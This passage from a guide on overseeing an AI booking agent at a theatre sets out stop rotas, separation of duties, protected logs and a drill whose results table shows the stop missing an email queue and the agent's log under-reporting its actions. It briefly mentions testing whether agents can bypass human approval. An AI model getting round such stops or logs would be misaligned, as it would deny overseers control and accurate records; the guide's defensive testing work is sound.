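Next, the theatre names someone to stop the agent. Anyone on the staff may press stop, but the duty manager must respond to alerts. If the manager doesn't answer within five minutes, the alert goes to a deputy, who has the same access and doesn't need to ask permission. The rota has to cover every hour the agent runs, so a theatre with nobody available at night should switch the agent off then.

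The response time comes from the table. The theatre allows ten minutes from an alert to a stop order, five each for the manager and the deputy. A refund made at 11:55 p.m. would leave only five minutes for a stop order, so the agent stops making refunds at 11:30.

The person who gives the agent a task shouldn't also approve its irreversible steps. The agencies' advice on separation of duties covers dividing roles between agents, but their firewall scenario shows why it should apply to people too, since the insider would have approved the deletion. A second person, however, knows less about what the first one wanted, so the requester should explain the purpose and the approver should check the actual effect. A business with only one employee can't separate the roles, but it can delay irreversible steps by a day.

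Finally, the theatre records every approval, refusal, unanswered request and stop order, with the time, the person and what the screen showed them. The theatre should keep this record where the agent can't write to it. The NCSC recommends preventing changes to logs where possible, so that investigators can trust them.

### A drill with pass conditions

The theatre tests all this on a copy of its booking system, with 2,000 made-up bookings and email addresses that don't reach anyone. The organisers tell the agent to move 600 bookings to a date when the theatre is closed. The duty manager and deputy know there will be a drill this month, but not when.

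The agent starts at 9:58 a.m. and moves 30 bookings a minute, so the alert goes out at 10:00. The manager is in a meeting and doesn't answer. The deputy gets the alert at 10:05 and presses stop at 10:08.

| Measure | Pass condition | Result | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert to stop order | 10 minutes at most | 8 minutes | Pass |
| Stop order to last action | 30 seconds at most | 3 minutes | Fail |
| Actions completed after the order | 5 at most | 47 | Fail |
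| Human login | A fresh administrator login within 5 minutes, from a device the agent has never used | 2 minutes | Pass |
| Time to restore the data | 60 minutes at most | 42 minutes | Pass |
| Restored data checked | All 2,000 bookings correct, including changes by staff during the drill | 1,997 correct | Fail |

The harness halted the agent within four seconds, and only two more bookings moved. The other 45 actions were confirmation emails. Each move automatically added one to a separate queue, which the stop didn't reach. That queue kept sending an email every four seconds until the deputy found it at 10:11. The agent's log showed only the two bookings, so the organisers would have missed the emails if they hadn't checked the mail service's record.

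The agent had also sent each email separately, so no message went to more than 20 people and the approval rule didn't apply. The list of powers showed moving a booking and emailing a customer as unrelated, although moving a booking led the agent to email the customer.

The restored copy was missing three changes that box-office staff had made after 9:58. It did contain 2,000 bookings, so a check that only counted them would have passed.

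The theatre can fix the stop by making it pause the email queue as well. But the queue had already sent 150 wrong emails by 10:08, when the stop was ordered, and a faster stop would not have recalled them. If every confirmation had also been held for 15 minutes, the first would have been due at 10:13, and no customer would have received one. Few people need a theatre confirmation within 15 minutes, so the delay would do almost no harm.

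The drill is worth repeating with different faults. In one version, the organisers change the administrator's password first, so the staff have to use the emergency account. In another, they cut the connection to the model halfway through the task, as would happen if its developer shut it down. IT Pro's interviewees recommend listing the business processes that depend on each model and planning a fallback for the important ones. The theatre could fall back on a spreadsheet and two people at the box office, if they can tell which bookings the agent had finished.

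### What a passed drill leaves open

If the theatre corrects these faults and passes the next drill, it will know that its staff can stop and reverse this kind of mistake when they get an alert. The organisers chose a mistake that would trigger the alert, so the drill gives little evidence of whether anyone would notice a subtler one. For example, no alert would have gone out if the agent had moved 40 bookings an hour to the wrong date.

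The agent in the drill also had no reason to get around the stop. The six agencies recommend separately testing whether an agent can bypass its safeguards, including human approval. That test requires people who try to make the agent bypass them, on a system where a bypass would be harmless.

A few passes are also weak statistical evidence. If a stop fails with probability *p* each time, independently, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A stop that fails in 26% of attempts would still pass ten drills in a row about 5% of the time, so ten passes can't rule out a failure rate of one in five. Engineers can estimate the technical part's failure rate more precisely, with little effort, by testing it automatically every night with a harmless agent. The human part is harder to test repeatedly, because staff who get an alert every night will soon assume that it's a drill.

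A drill result also goes out of date, because a new model may work faster, a new tool may add another queue, or the deputy may leave. The theatre should repeat the full drill after any such change, and at least every few months even if nothing seems to have changed.
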